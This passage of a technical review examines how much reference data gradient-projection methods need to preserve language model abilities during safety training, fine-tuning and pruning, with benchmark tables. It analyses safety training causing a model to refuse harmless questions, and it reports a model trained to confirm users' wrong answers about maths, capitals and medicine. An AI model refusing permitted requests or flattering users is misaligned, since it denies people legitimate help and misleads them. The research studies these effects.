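| 100 | 3.37 | 64.33 | 3.54 | 63.22 |
| 150 | 3.24 | 61.92 | 3.47 | 63.03 |
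| 200 | 3.35 | 63.40 | 3.61 | 63.03 |

The IFEval scores after DPO correspond to 331, 348, 335 and 343 correct answers out of 541, which show no trend. A large trend was not possible because DPO without projection reduced the number of correct answers by only six, leaving almost nothing to recover.

SFT did more damage than DPO, so it is a better test. Under SFT without projection, the model lost 38 correct answers on IFEval. OGPSA recovered 24 of them with 50 reference samples and 31 with 200, a difference small enough to be noise. On SimpleQA, 50 samples restored the score to about its original level under both SFT and DPO.

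This is surprising if the reference gradients are as noisy as those measured in pretraining. With a gradient noise scale of 200, an average over 50 samples would remove only about 20% of the interference, so quadrupling the sample should help a lot. The noise scale along the direction that mattered for SimpleQA was probably much lower, perhaps a few dozen samples or less. It may also have fallen during training. Once safety training starts to damage the reference tasks, their losses rise and their mean gradient grows, which makes that gradient easier to estimate at the next refresh.

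The results may also be flat because OGPSA computes its reference gradients on mini-batches. If each mini-batch has fewer than 50 samples, all four settings average the same number of samples at each refresh, and the experiment varied only the pool they were drawn from. In either case, the samples always came from the same two domains, so the results concern estimation error, not coverage.

Using more reference samples did not reduce safety. After DPO, the StrongReject score rose slightly, from 70.69 with 50 samples to 72.64 with 200. This fits the theory, because adding samples does not enlarge OGPSA's protected subspace.

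### The number of reference samples in NSPO

For NSPO, Niu and colleagues conclude that general ability rises steadily and safety declines as the sample grows from about 500 to 2,000. Their detailed results for the Qwen model only partly follow this trend. In the table, mean ability is the average over all seven general benchmarks, and mean harmful rate is the average share of harmful answers over the six safety benchmarks with detailed results.

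| Reference samples | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | Mean ability | SORRY-Bench harmful rate | ALERT harmful rate | Mean harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 82.11 | 36.40 | 58.77 | 20.91% | 0.56% | 4.11% |
| 1,024 | 83.09 | 38.50 | 59.34 | 23.86% | 0.71% | 4.89% |
| 1,536 | 83.17 | 38.50 | 59.41 | 23.64% | 0.83% | 4.76% |
| 2,048 | 82.49 | 38.50 | 59.22 | 22.73% | 1.21% | 4.53% |

Most of the change happens between 512 and 1,024 samples, and OlympiadBench accounts for about half of the rise in mean ability. Mean ability is lower with 2,048 samples than with 1,024. The mean harmful rate also falls after 1,024 samples, contrary to the stated trend.

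Many of these differences amount to only a few answers. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe requests, so its harmful rates correspond to 92, 105, 104 and 100 harmful answers. On ALERT, a set of about 2,500 adversarial prompts, the number of harmful answers roughly doubles, from about 14 to 30, which is the best support for the claim that larger samples reduce safety. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the number falls from one to zero.

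Even with the smallest sample, the model's mean ability stayed close to the 58.87 it scored before safety training. The experiment therefore found no evidence that NSPO needs more than about 500 samples to protect performance on common benchmarks. It did not test smaller samples, so we don't know at what size protection would begin to fail.

### Eigenvalue threshold and refresh period

Niu and colleagues also tested NSPO's eigenvalue threshold at 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005. Lowering the threshold traded some safety for ability, as expected, but the effect was very small. The hundredfold reduction raised mean ability from 59.13 to 59.32 and the mean harmful rate from 4.22% to 4.71%. LiveCodeBench scores rose steadily from 23.67 to 24.25, while MATH scores fell from 75.10 to 74.70.

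Directions with eigenvalues between these thresholds therefore seem to matter little for the seven general benchmarks. They could still matter for rare skills, which these benchmarks do not test.

How often Sun and colleagues recomputed OGPSA's protected subspace mattered far more than the sample size. When they computed it only once, the model scored 1.50 on SimpleQA after DPO, slightly less than without projection. Recomputing it every 10 updates raised the score to 2.91, every 5 updates to 3.35 and every 2 updates to 3.49. After SFT, the model scored 1.02 when they computed the subspace once and between 3.56 and 3.68 when they recomputed it every 5, 15 or 30 updates.

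Using 200 samples per domain barely protected factual answers when OGPSA used them only at the start of training. This may be because loss gradients contain little information while the model still does the reference tasks well, and only later show which changes are starting to cause damage.

Frequent refreshing may lower MMLU scores. They fell with each increase in refresh frequency, from 73.29 to 71.36 after SFT and from 74.93 to 72.36 after DPO. Each drop is within the noise, but both series show the same trend, which suggests a real effect. One possible cause is that a more accurate projection also removes more of the changes that would have helped an ability outside the reference set. IFEval scores show no such pattern. After DPO, they were highest with a refresh every 5 updates (63.40) and lowest with one every 2 updates (59.89).

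### Reference domains in NSPO

Niu and colleagues compared reference data drawn only from code, maths or general text with a mixture of all three. They conclude that the mixture preserves general ability best, but on the Qwen model mean ability was 59.34 with the mixture, 59.33 with either general text or maths alone, and 59.17 with code alone.

Matching the reference data more closely to the test did not help either. The maths reference produced the lowest GSM8K score of the four (82.94), and general text the highest (83.40). On LiveCodeBench, the maths reference did slightly better than the code reference. The largest difference was on AlpacaEval, where the model scored 92.36 with code and 94.41 with the mixture. Code may cover general instructions less well because it contains less ordinary prose than the other sources, but the difference is less than twice its standard error.

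The paper reports four sets of scores for Qwen at what appear to be the default settings or very close to them, and the differences among them give an idea of how much noise to expect. GSM8K ranges from 81.96 to 83.17, OlympiadBench from 37.60 to 39.10 and the SORRY-Bench harmful rate from 19.54% to 23.86%. Changing the source of the reference data moved GSM8K and OlympiadBench by less than these spreads, and SORRY-Bench by the same amount as its spread.

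The results with the mixture and those with 1,024 samples are also identical on all seven general benchmarks, so they probably come from the same trained model. Yet the harmful rate on JailbreakBench, which has 100 requests, is 2% for one and 4% for the other. The evaluation alone can apparently change this score by two percentage points.

NSPO kept the model's ability in every tested domain even when the reference data came from only one, unlike the same reinforcement learning without the constraint. Reference data from one domain therefore seems to protect common abilities in the others. This is plausible for NSPO because texts on different subjects share many input directions.

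### Reference domains in OGPSA

The choice of domain made a larger difference for OGPSA. The table shows results for the Qwen model after SFT with reference data from UltraFeedback (general instructions), HaluEval (factual answers), both together, or GSM8K (maths problems).

| Reference data | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU | HHH | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 3.33 | 64.33 | 73.50 | 88.77 | 44.83 |
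| SFT without projection | 0.79 | 57.30 | 72.00 | 88.34 | 90.48 |
| UltraFeedback only | 1.16 | 58.04 | 73.36 | 87.50 | 91.60 |
| HaluEval only | 3.70 | 62.85 | 73.14 | 87.92 | 86.09 |
| Both, averaged into one direction | 3.49 | 63.40 | 72.50 | 88.74 | 88.60 |
| Both, as two directions | 3.61 | 63.03 | 73.21 | 87.07 | 87.43 |
| GSM8K only | 3.44 | 60.63 | 73.07 | 90.38 | 91.23 |

Although UltraFeedback consists of instructions, using it alone gave little protection, even to IFEval. Using HaluEval alone worked nearly as well as using both domains. The second direction therefore added little under SFT, and averaging both domains into one direction worked about as well as keeping a separate direction for each.

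The results with DPO were somewhat different. The SimpleQA score was 1.94 with UltraFeedback alone, 3.17 with HaluEval alone and 3.35 with two directions. The HHH score was also highest with two directions, at 90.68, compared with 88.74 for UltraFeedback alone and 87.54 for HaluEval alone. Sun and colleagues conclude that one direction is too narrow and that reference data should match the abilities to be preserved. The higher SimpleQA score with HaluEval than with UltraFeedback supports the second claim, but the results with GSM8K count against it.

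### Maths problems as the only reference data

In the GSM8K test, Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 school maths problems and repeated the SFT. The SimpleQA score was 0.79 without projection and 3.44 with it, slightly above its level before safety training. The IFEval score rose from 57.30 to 60.63 with projection. No GSM8K problem requires an obscure fact or the kind of formatting rules used in IFEval, so this test is the closest either paper comes to measuring protection outside the reference set.

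The gain on SimpleQA is more certain than the gain on IFEval. On SimpleQA, the model answered about 149 questions correctly instead of 34, far more than chance could explain. On IFEval, it got 328 prompts right instead of 310, which recovers 18 of the 38 it had lost and could be partly noise. On MMLU, it answered about 15 more of the 1,400 questions correctly. On AIME, a maths competition with 30 problems a year, its score rose from 8.82% to 10.98% for 2024 and from 6.08% to 7.65% for 2025, a gain of less than one problem in each year.

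Some abilities did not benefit from projection. The AdvGLUE score was 69.58 with projection, 69.48 without it, and 77.55 before safety training. The GPQA score went from 33.00 to 32.66. The evidence that projection protects abilities outside the reference set therefore comes mainly from SimpleQA.

One explanation is that maths and factual recall share capability directions. Solving a word problem requires the model to understand a question, find the relevant information and state a result, and answering a factual question requires much the same steps. If safety training damages these shared operations, the damage can show up in a maths gradient, and projection can prevent it. This would be the favourable case in transfer theory, where a few tasks cover many others.

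A study of weight changes by Ponkshe and colleagues gives this explanation some indirect support. They fine-tuned models on useful and on harmful data and measured how much of each update lay along the main directions of the earlier alignment training. That share grew steadily as they included more directions, and no small set of directions stood out as specific to safety. If safety and usefulness share directions this widely, different useful abilities probably do too, but they did not compare maths with factual recall.

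The other explanation is that projection preserved the model's general tendency to answer questions. All the target answers in the safety data are refusals, so SFT may teach the model to refuse or evade harmless questions as well as harmful ones. A model that declines a SimpleQA question does not get it right, even if it could have answered correctly. Any reference task with a real answer, including a maths problem, has a gradient that opposes general refusal. Removing that one direction from the safety updates would raise scores on many unrelated tests without protecting the knowledge needed to answer them.

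Several of the results fit this explanation:

- After SFT and DPO with LoRA, the Qwen model scored 100.00 on StrongReject and 0.00 on SimpleQA, but it still scored 64.79 on MMLU. It is unlikely that the model lost every fact in SimpleQA and kept most of its exam knowledge. Widespread refusal is a simpler explanation.
- On the Llama model, SFT and DPO with replay raised SimpleQA to 4.05, more than twice the 1.90 it scored before safety training. Ten thousand general instructions are unlikely to have taught the model that many obscure facts, but they could have made it more willing to guess.
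- OGPSA protected SimpleQA only when it refreshed its subspace. The original model is already willing to answer, so its reference gradients have little reason to point along that direction until refusals begin to spread.

Studies of refusal also suggest that a single direction can have a broad effect. *Safety at One Shot* found that different refusal examples have similar gradients and affect the same layers in similar ways. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* studied how safety fine-tuning changes the internal representations of Llama 3 8B. It found that one dominant direction governs refusal and that several smaller directions correspond to features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories. Neither study shows that the direction that governs refusal also controls how often the model refuses harmless questions.

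Willingness alone does not easily explain why UltraFeedback protected SimpleQA much less than GSM8K did, since UltraFeedback also consists of questions with real answers. The length of the answers may be the reason. A model usually commits to answering or refusing in its first few words, and in a long answer those words make up only a small part of the loss. HaluEval's answers are often very short, GSM8K's solutions take a few sentences, and UltraFeedback's answers are often much longer. Protection of both SimpleQA and IFEval followed the same order, with HaluEval best and UltraFeedback worst. This is only a conjecture from three datasets that differ in many other ways, but cutting the UltraFeedback answers down to their first sentence would be an easy way to test it.

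The DPO results are a more serious difficulty. With HaluEval, the DPO gradient depends on the difference between a correct answer and a hallucinated one. A general willingness to answer makes both more likely, so it should mostly cancel out. Using HaluEval as reference data still raised the SimpleQA score from 1.57 to 3.17, which suggests that its gradient contained something specific to factual accuracy. The maths-only test used SFT, where this cancellation does not occur.

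The model's willingness to answer harmless questions is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the gain from using GSM8K as the reference data, though shared capability directions may also contribute. StrongReject stayed at 91.23 with this reference, so the model still learned to refuse harmful requests. If willingness is the explanation, projection must have kept those refusals from spreading to harmless questions.

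### Tests that would separate the explanations

The simplest way to test whether SFT reduced the model's knowledge or only its willingness to answer is to count how many questions each model attempts, which SimpleQA's grading records. Suppose the original model attempted 4,200 questions and got 144 right, while the model after SFT attempted 1,000 and got 34 right. Both would be correct on about 3.4% of their attempts, which would mean that SFT had made the model less willing to answer but left its knowledge intact. If the model after SFT still attempted 4,200 questions and got only 34 right, it would have lost the ability to recall the facts.

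A model might also decline mainly the questions whose answers it does not know, so its accuracy on the questions it attempts would overstate its knowledge. To avoid this, a researcher can begin every answer with the same words, such as "The answer is", and measure the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation. Researchers can also use XSTest, a benchmark of harmful questions and harmless ones that look harmful. Sun and colleagues used only the harmful questions, but the harmless ones would directly show how far refusals had spread.

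A more decisive experiment would replace the maths problems with 200 trivial requests, such as copying a sentence, each paired with a correct response. These requests need almost no knowledge or reasoning, but the model still has to comply. If they protected SimpleQA and IFEval as well as GSM8K does, willingness to comply would explain the effect. If GSM8K protected them much better, that would be evidence for shared capabilities. Researchers could also repeat the maths-only test with DPO, using pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Willingness should mostly cancel out within these pairs, so a recovery in SimpleQA would favour shared directions.

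Comparing the gradients could show how much each explanation contributes. Suppose the gradients for maths and for factual questions have a cosine of 0.5 during safety training, and each has a cosine of 0.7 with the gradient for trivial requests. The trivial direction then accounts for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the 0.5, and the remaining 0.01 comes from other directions.

The two explanations lead to different expectations for unseen capabilities. If projection protects willingness, a few dozen samples from almost any domain with short answers could keep the model from refusing harmless requests, including those that need a rare skill, but the model could still get worse at the skill itself. If maths and factual recall share capability directions, projection would protect skills too, although less so for those that have less in common with ordinary tasks.

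### What the designs can show

These experiments provide good evidence that a small reference set reduces performance losses on common benchmarks. OGPSA reduced these losses in two model families, at three sizes of Qwen, and under both SFT and DPO. But the largest model has only 8 billion parameters, and larger models may have more specialized skills that a small reference set would miss.

The evidence on how many domains are needed is much weaker. Sun and colleagues tested one and two directions, but not three. Niu and colleagues compared three single domains with one mixture. Neither paper varies the number of samples and domains together, so there is no curve showing how protection grows with the number of domains.

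OGPSA's tables also contain small inconsistencies. The main results for Qwen after SFT combine scores from two runs, since the StrongReject and HHH scores match the run with 150 samples per domain and the SimpleQA score matches the run with 200. The HHH score is 89.97 in one of these runs and 87.07 in the other. The GPQA score after plain SFT is 34.18 in the main results and 33.00 in the maths-only test. The HHH score after plain DPO is 87.52 in one place and 86.28 in another. These inconsistencies don't affect the large changes in SimpleQA, but they are a reason to ignore differences of one or two points.

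The implementation also differs from the theory because the public *OGPSA* code from Sun, Zhang and colleagues uses the AdamW optimizer, which can partly undo the projection. The code's example command for DPO lists only UltraFeedback as reference data, although the paper describes both UltraFeedback and HaluEval. The measured protection therefore results from the whole training procedure and may differ from what exact projection would give.

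Neither paper compared performance with and without projection on a rare skill held out of the reference data, such as translation from a particular language. SimpleQA comes closest, because it asks for obscure facts that each appear rarely in training data, but the published scores are only totals. The original Qwen model answered about 144 questions correctly, and the model trained with the maths reference answered about 149. These could be almost the same questions, or the trained model could have lost many of the original facts and guessed others correctly. Comparing the answers question by question would show which happened, with no new training needed if the model outputs are still available.

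## Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning and model compression

Researchers who fine-tune or compress language models have varied reference data far more widely than safety researchers have. Many of their methods also protect a model with statistics from a small sample, which they call calibration data. These researchers have compared up to 15 data sources and sample sizes from 16 to 1,024 examples. Beyond about a hundred examples, the source usually mattered more than the number. In one pruning experiment, a model lost almost all its programming ability when the calibration data came from ordinary web text.

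### Why compression needs reference data

Pruning shrinks a model by setting many of its weights to zero, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Both change what every layer computes, so developers use reference data to find the changes that least affect the model's outputs. SparseGPT, a widely used pruning method, uses this data to build essentially the same matrix of layer inputs, KKᵀ, as NSPO. It removes the weights that matter least to the layer's outputs on the reference data and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Wanda, a simpler method, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products.

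In the earlier example of a single layer, the weights were (2, 1, 5) and the reference input was (1, 2, 0). Wanda's products are 2, 2 and 0, so it removes the third weight, even though that weight is the largest. The output on the reference input stays at 4, but the output on the unseen input (0, 0, 1) falls from 5 to 0. NSPO doesn't protect the output on this unseen input either, because the reference input has a zero in the third position.

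### The number of samples

He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, compressed a Llama and a Qwen model with two pruning and two quantization methods, using 16 to 256 reference samples. For most abilities, adding more samples helped little after 64 to 128. Pruning was more sensitive to the number of samples than quantization. For example, pruning the Llama model with SparseGPT using too few samples reduced its maths score by 17.9%.

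Programming scores sometimes fell as the sample grew. After quantization with GPTQ, the Qwen model scored 57.67% with 16 examples and 34.03% with 128. A larger sample is therefore not always safer for an ability it may not represent. He and colleagues suggest that a larger sample can include examples that suit a specialized task badly.

A study of image captioning separates the number of samples from their domain more clearly. In *When Is Rank-1 Enough?*, Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model with LoRA restricted to a single direction per layer. They estimated a starting direction from image-caption pairs by averaging the difference between the model's internal representations of the image and the caption. The table reports CIDEr, which measures how closely the model's captions match human ones.

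| Reference pairs | Source | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | COCO (same as the task) | 109.99 |
| 64 | COCO | 137.68 |
| 256 | COCO | 142.05 |
| 1,024 | COCO | 140.03 |
| 256 | Flickr30k (another photo collection) | 108.85 |
| 256 | Half COCO, half Flickr30k | 141.91 |

The best result came with 256 pairs, but the difference from 1,024 is within the noise. Zhao and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.44 points between training runs, and another run with 256 COCO pairs scored 140.56. The sharp rise from 16 to 64 pairs is consistent with averaging reducing the noise in a single direction, as it does for each of OGPSA's two gradients.

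The result with Flickr30k looks like a coverage error. With 256 pairs from the wrong collection, the model did about as badly as with 16 from the right one, even though both collections consist of everyday photographs with captions. However, a poor estimate slows learning here because this method trains along the estimated direction. Projection forbids movement along that direction, so a poor estimate would leave an ability unprotected.

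### Matching the subject

In a separate experiment, He and colleagues replaced general text from Wikipedia with questions on a single subject. The table gives the resulting change in score, in percentage points, averaged over both models and all four compression methods.

| Reference data | Commonsense | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | +4.4 | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| Maths questions | −1.7 | +5.3 | −1.9 |
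| Code questions | −2.2 | −2.5 | +5.2 |

Each subject raised scores on its own tests and lowered them on the others. The losses were small, but the score fell in all 48 combinations of model, compression method and unmatched subject.

The form of the samples can matter as much as their subject. In the subject comparison, commonsense questions lowered the Qwen model's maths score after AWQ quantization to 45.21%. When He and colleagues added written-out reasoning to those questions, the score was 51.84%, compared with 47.34% with general text. Step-by-step reasoning about everyday situations apparently uses some of the same input directions as maths, so a list of subjects can be a poor guide to what a reference set covers.

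The language of the reference data also had a large effect. After quantization with GPTQ, the Llama model scored 31.22% on maths with English web text as reference data, but only 16.72% with Japanese web text. On multilingual tests, reference data in the language of the test worked better than English. These multilingual tests are the closest He and colleagues come to testing a less common skill, and they suggest that English samples only partly protect abilities in other languages.

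### Leaving a domain out

The largest effects come from heavier pruning. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed up to 60% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared 15 single sources of calibration data with mixtures, always using 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and averaged the results over eight random samples. They measured retention, the pruned model's score divided by the original's.

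The table shows retention for the Llama model after SparseGPT removed 60% of its weights. C4 is a large collection of web pages, and MetaMath consists of rewritten maths problems with solutions. The mixture draws equally on general text, commonsense, code and maths.

| Reference data | General | Commonsense | Code | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.74% | 84.35% | 0.41% | 14.47% | 39.99% |
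| Wikipedia | 56.36% | 81.97% | 7.08% | 18.64% | 41.01% |
| GSM8K | 50.82% | 84.59% | 11.07% | 49.06% | 48.88% |
| MetaMath | 46.20% | 81.83% | 19.87% | 52.16% | 50.02% |
| Mixture | 59.69% | 85.32% | 52.34% | 37.76% | 58.78% |
| Mixture without code | 57.23% | 84.01% | 19.87% | 36.12% | 49.31% |
| Mixture without maths | 56.78% | 83.55% | 49.02% | 18.64% | 52.00% |

With C4 as the reference set, the model kept its commonsense performance but could barely write a working program. Adding the other three domains raised code retention to 52.34%, although the mixture contained only 32 sequences of code, or about 65,000 tokens. Developers who tested only commonsense would have missed the difference, because those scores varied by just 2.85 points across the main reference sets.

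The mixture without code is the closest test in this literature of how well an unseen capability is protected. Code retention fell from 52.34% with the full mixture to 19.87% without code, which is still far above the 0.41% with C4. The other domains therefore seem to account for a little over a third of the full mixture's improvement over C4. The same calculation for maths gives about a fifth.

These two figures may come from a copying error, because the mixture without code has exactly the same code score as MetaMath alone, and the mixture without maths has exactly the same maths score as Wikipedia. The results for single sources still support the same conclusion. GSM8K contains no programs, yet the Llama model kept 11.07% of its code score with GSM8K and 0.41% with C4. The Qwen model kept 24.76% with GSM8K, 39.15% with MetaMath and 6.25% with C4.

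This conflicts with He and colleagues' finding that maths questions slightly reduced programming scores. The amount of pruning does not explain the conflict, because Xu and colleagues still found better code retention with GSM8K (76.27%) than with C4 (71.96%) at 40% pruning. The results may differ because GSM8K and MetaMath include full worked solutions, which proceed through exact steps as programs do.

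The choice of reference data mattered less when pruning did less damage. For the Llama model, the mixture's lead over C4 in average retention was 4.62 points with 30% of the weights removed and 18.79 points with 60% removed. The choice also mattered less with the pruning method Wanda, under which average retention at 60% varied by only 4.44 points across the main reference sets. SparseGPT also uses the reference samples to adjust the surviving weights, which may be why it depends on them more. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the mixture retained 75.15% under SparseGPT, 5.82 points more than the best single source in that comparison.

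### Which properties predicted retention

Xu and colleagues also looked for properties that would identify good reference data before pruning. They measured six properties of the 15 single sources and compared each with retention in four groups of abilities under two pruning methods. Only one of the 48 rank correlations remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Sources that repeated four-word phrases more often preserved general language ability less well under Wanda, with a correlation of −0.79.

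The pattern for perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model, was weaker. More surprising text tended to preserve general ability better, with correlations of 0.71 under Wanda and 0.55 under SparseGPT. But it tended to preserve maths less well under Wanda (−0.53) and code less well under SparseGPT (−0.59). If this pattern is real, choosing all the samples by a single perplexity target would protect some abilities better and others worse.

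The number of ability groups that a source covered did not predict retention, but this may only be because the labels were crude. C4 was labelled as covering one of the four groups and MetaMath as covering three. C4 is a collection of web pages, so it probably contains some code and maths, but too little to affect a sample of 128 sequences.

To check that the mixture had not just been tuned to their tests, Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on tasks they had not used to build the reference data or in the main tests. The mixture retained 64.40% on the Llama model, compared with 56.56% for MetaMath and 44.37% for C4. On the Qwen model, the figures were 72.34%, 64.46% and 56.11%. The new tasks still belonged to the same four groups, so the results show that protection extends to new questions within a domain, but they are weaker evidence about domains the mixture leaves out. When GSM8K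 was the only source, the Llama model kept 84.5% of its score on the new maths tasks but only 7.0% on the new programming tasks.

### Scaling updates by two sets of data

Fine-tuning is closer to safety training than compression is, because it also changes a model by following gradients. Kim, de Wynter and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace*, present a method, OGE, that weighs what each direction contributes to the new task against the damage it could do to old abilities. They record the layer inputs from the new task and from reference data, and form a matrix of input products from each, C_task and C_pre. For an input direction v, they compute the ratio

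γ = (vᵀC_task v)/(vᵀC_pre v)

A high ratio means the new task uses the direction much more than the reference data do. OGE solves C_task v = γC_pre v to find a set of directions, each with its own ratio γ, and multiplies the update along each one by γ/(γ + λ). By default λ is 1, and no multiplier can fall below 0.3. If a direction has an energy of 4 in the task data and 1 in the reference data, γ is 4 and the multiplier is 0.8. With the energies reversed, γ is 0.25 and the formula gives 0.2, which OGE raises to 0.3.

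OGE therefore never blocks a direction completely, unlike NSPO. It also works in coordinates that enlarge updates along directions with little energy in the reference data. Kim and colleagues add 0.01 to each eigenvalue of C_pre and divide the update along the corresponding direction by the square root of the result. Before the multiplier is applied, this scales a direction with a reference energy of 100 by 0.1 and a direction with no reference energy by 10. An unseen capability that relies on the second direction could then degrade more than under ordinary training, so OGE may need broader reference data than a method that only removes directions.

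### Reference text written by a model

Fine-tuning methods of this kind often take their reference data from NQ Open, a set of short factual questions. Kim and colleagues argue that a single dataset covers too little of what a model learned in pretraining, so they propose using text the model generates itself. They prompt the model with only the beginning-of-text token, sample 128 to 512 tokens, and repeat this until 2,000 samples have passed filters for duplicates and repetitive text.

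Their justification is a theorem that a sufficiently large transformer can match the distribution of its pretraining data as closely as desired. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, not that training found them. Even a perfect match would reproduce rare skills only at their original frequency, so 2,000 samples would still miss many of them.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths and measuring its performance on nine other benchmarks. Three of their reference sets came from Qwen3 models of different sizes.

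| Training | Average of nine benchmarks | Average without GPQA | NQ Open | New maths task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.54 | 36.08 | 8.81 | – |
| LoRA without protection | 34.64 | 35.51 | 6.06 | 42.74 |
| OGE, NQ Open questions | 36.28 | 36.85 | 7.73 | 44.28 |
| OGE, text from the 0.6B model | 35.62 | 36.17 | 6.34 | 43.62 |
| OGE, text from the 1.7B model | 35.98 | 36.70 | 7.00 | 43.52 |
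| OGE, text from the 4B model | 36.54 | 36.82 | 7.25 | 44.02 |

Text from the 4-billion-parameter model gave the highest average, but NQ Open did better than text from the two smaller models, including the one Kim and colleagues were fine-tuning. The 4B text's 0.26-point lead over NQ Open comes entirely from GPQA, where the scores correspond to 68 and 63 correct answers out of 198. Without GPQA, the two reference sets are practically level.

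There was also little loss to prevent in this test, because fine-tuning without protection lowered the average by only 0.9 points. All four versions of OGE finished above the original model, so the training must have raised some scores rather than only preserving them. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how well either reference set covers abilities that are at risk.

Kim and colleagues also changed the reference data for two older methods, CorDA and LoRA-Null. Both use reference inputs to set the starting values of LoRA's small added matrices but do not constrain training afterwards. Switching from NQ Open to text from the 4B model raised CorDA's average from 32.58 to 32.97 and LoRA-Null's from 34.77 to 35.30. CorDA still did worse than LoRA without protection.

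The switch even improved the scores on NQ Open itself, from 5.73 to 7.50 with CorDA and from 5.37 to 7.45 with LoRA-Null. The amount of data may be the reason. Kim and colleagues used 256 questions from NQ Open but 2,000 generated texts. At about ten tokens per question, the questions supply around 2,500 input vectors, too few to span the input space of a layer with 6,144 inputs. The generated texts supply at least 256,000. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the data's source from the effect of sample size.

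A further test with Llama-2-7B better supports the claim about coverage. As Kim and colleagues raised the minimum multiplier, which weakens the protection, the version with NQ Open questions mostly kept its score on NQ Open, but its scores fell on two other sets of factual questions. The version with generated text retained its scores more evenly across all three.

Pruning experiments suggest that generated text is more useful when the model is prompted for particular domains. When Xu and colleagues used text that Llama had written without a topic, average retention was 46.67%, compared with 39.99% for C4. Prompting the model for equal amounts of four kinds of text raised retention to 49.20%. Choosing samples with suitable perplexity and little repetition raised it to 57.08%, close to the 58.78% for the mixture of real data. On Qwen, the chosen samples did slightly better than real data,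 with 75.79% against 74.00%. Generated text can therefore replace missing datasets, but someone still has to name the domains, and a model may write poor examples of skills it has barely learned.

### Protection without reference data

Other methods avoid the question of reference-data coverage by using only the model's weights. Singular value decomposition ranks a weight matrix's input directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. MiLoRA starts LoRA's added matrices in the weakest directions, and OPLoRA uses projection to keep them out of the strongest ones throughout training. Both methods are based on the assumption that the strongest directions carry the abilities worth preserving.

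In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues compared these methods with ones that use reference data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on maths, code or general instructions and measured its average score on three sets of factual questions. The score before fine-tuning was 25.10.

| Method | Reference data | After maths | After code | After instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | None | 17.74 | 23.57 | 18.94 |
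| MiLoRA | None | 19.50 | 22.72 | 21.55 |
| OPLoRA | None | 19.76 | 19.83 | 21.39 |
| CorDA | NQ Open | 20.05 | 22.92 | 22.37 |
| LoRA-Null | NQ Open | 21.22 | 23.16 | 23.06 |
| OGE | Generated text | 26.06 | 25.63 | 23.71 |

CorDA and LoRA-Null preserved more than the two methods without reference data in all three cases. But their reference data came from one of the three test sets, and the other two also consist of factual questions, so the comparison favours CorDA and LoRA-Null. After training on code, all four older methods did worse than plain LoRA. OPLoRA also learned less maths, scoring 17.92 on the new tasks compared with 24.50 for plain LoRA.

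Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Fora*, made a cleaner comparison by changing only the source of the protected directions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to translate between English and Chinese, then fine-tuned it on a grammar task while trying to preserve its translation ability. Perplexity on translations, where lower is better, was 4.35 before the second stage. Afterwards it was 4.74 without protection, 4.86 with projection away from the strongest weight directions, and 4.39 with projection away from the main directions of translation inputs. The pattern was the same when they preserved maths and taught translation. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 49.70% to 47.43% without protection, to 47.05% with weight directions protected, and to 48.84% with input directions protected.

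Sixteen input directions per layer were enough for these results, and using between 4 and 64 changed GSM8K accuracy by no more than 0.4 points. However, Zhou and Xie always took their reference data from the ability they wanted to keep. Their experiment shows that a matching sample helps preserve that ability, but they did not test its effect on other abilities.

*Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Bao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents SPACE, which gets better results without reference data. SPACE leaves training unchanged and corrects the finished model. For each weight matrix, it finds the smallest set of strong directions that holds half of the total squared weight, and restores the original behaviour along them. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on maths, the correction raised its average score on six other benchmarks by 2.26 points and its maths score by 2.85 points. The average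 gain outside the training domain was positive for every model tested, from 2 to 14 billion parameters.

These averages can hide a large remaining loss. Training Llama-3.1-8B on maths lowered its IFEval score from 81.89 to 29.14, and SPACE raised it only to 36.81. On Qwen2.5-7B, simple weight averaging improved the other benchmarks by 2.17 points, nearly as much as SPACE, but it helped less on maths.

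The main objection to all these methods is that a capability can depend on weak weight directions. Suppose a layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 1. The first direction holds 99% of the squared weights, so a method like SPACE would protect only that one. But if an unseen capability uses the input (0.1, 5), the layer outputs (1, 5), and most of that output comes through the unprotected second direction.

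Kim and colleagues cite evidence that weak directions carry basic abilities, and an experiment by Bao and colleagues supports this. When Bao and colleagues reversed the training along the weakest directions instead of the strongest, abilities outside the training domain recovered strongly, while the maths score gained almost nothing. This result has another possible explanation. If they chose the weak directions, like the strong ones, to hold half of the squared weights, there must be many more weak directions than strong ones, and reversing the changes along them would undo most of the training. A comparison with the same number of random directions would help distinguish the two explanations.

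### Narrow data for protecting alignment

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues studied the reverse of the safety-training problem: how to teach a model a task without harming its alignment. They compared seven methods, using a small alignment dataset to protect the model's behaviour. One method was gradient projection, which here removes the task gradient's component along the alignment gradient.

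In one experiment, a two-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained to find greatest common divisors. In some of the training examples, a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always correct, so the model learned to agree, and afterwards it confirmed wrong answers even when it could produce the right ones. It did this for divisors, other maths questions, capital cities and medical advice. The reference data consisted only of replies that corrected users' mistakes about capital cities.

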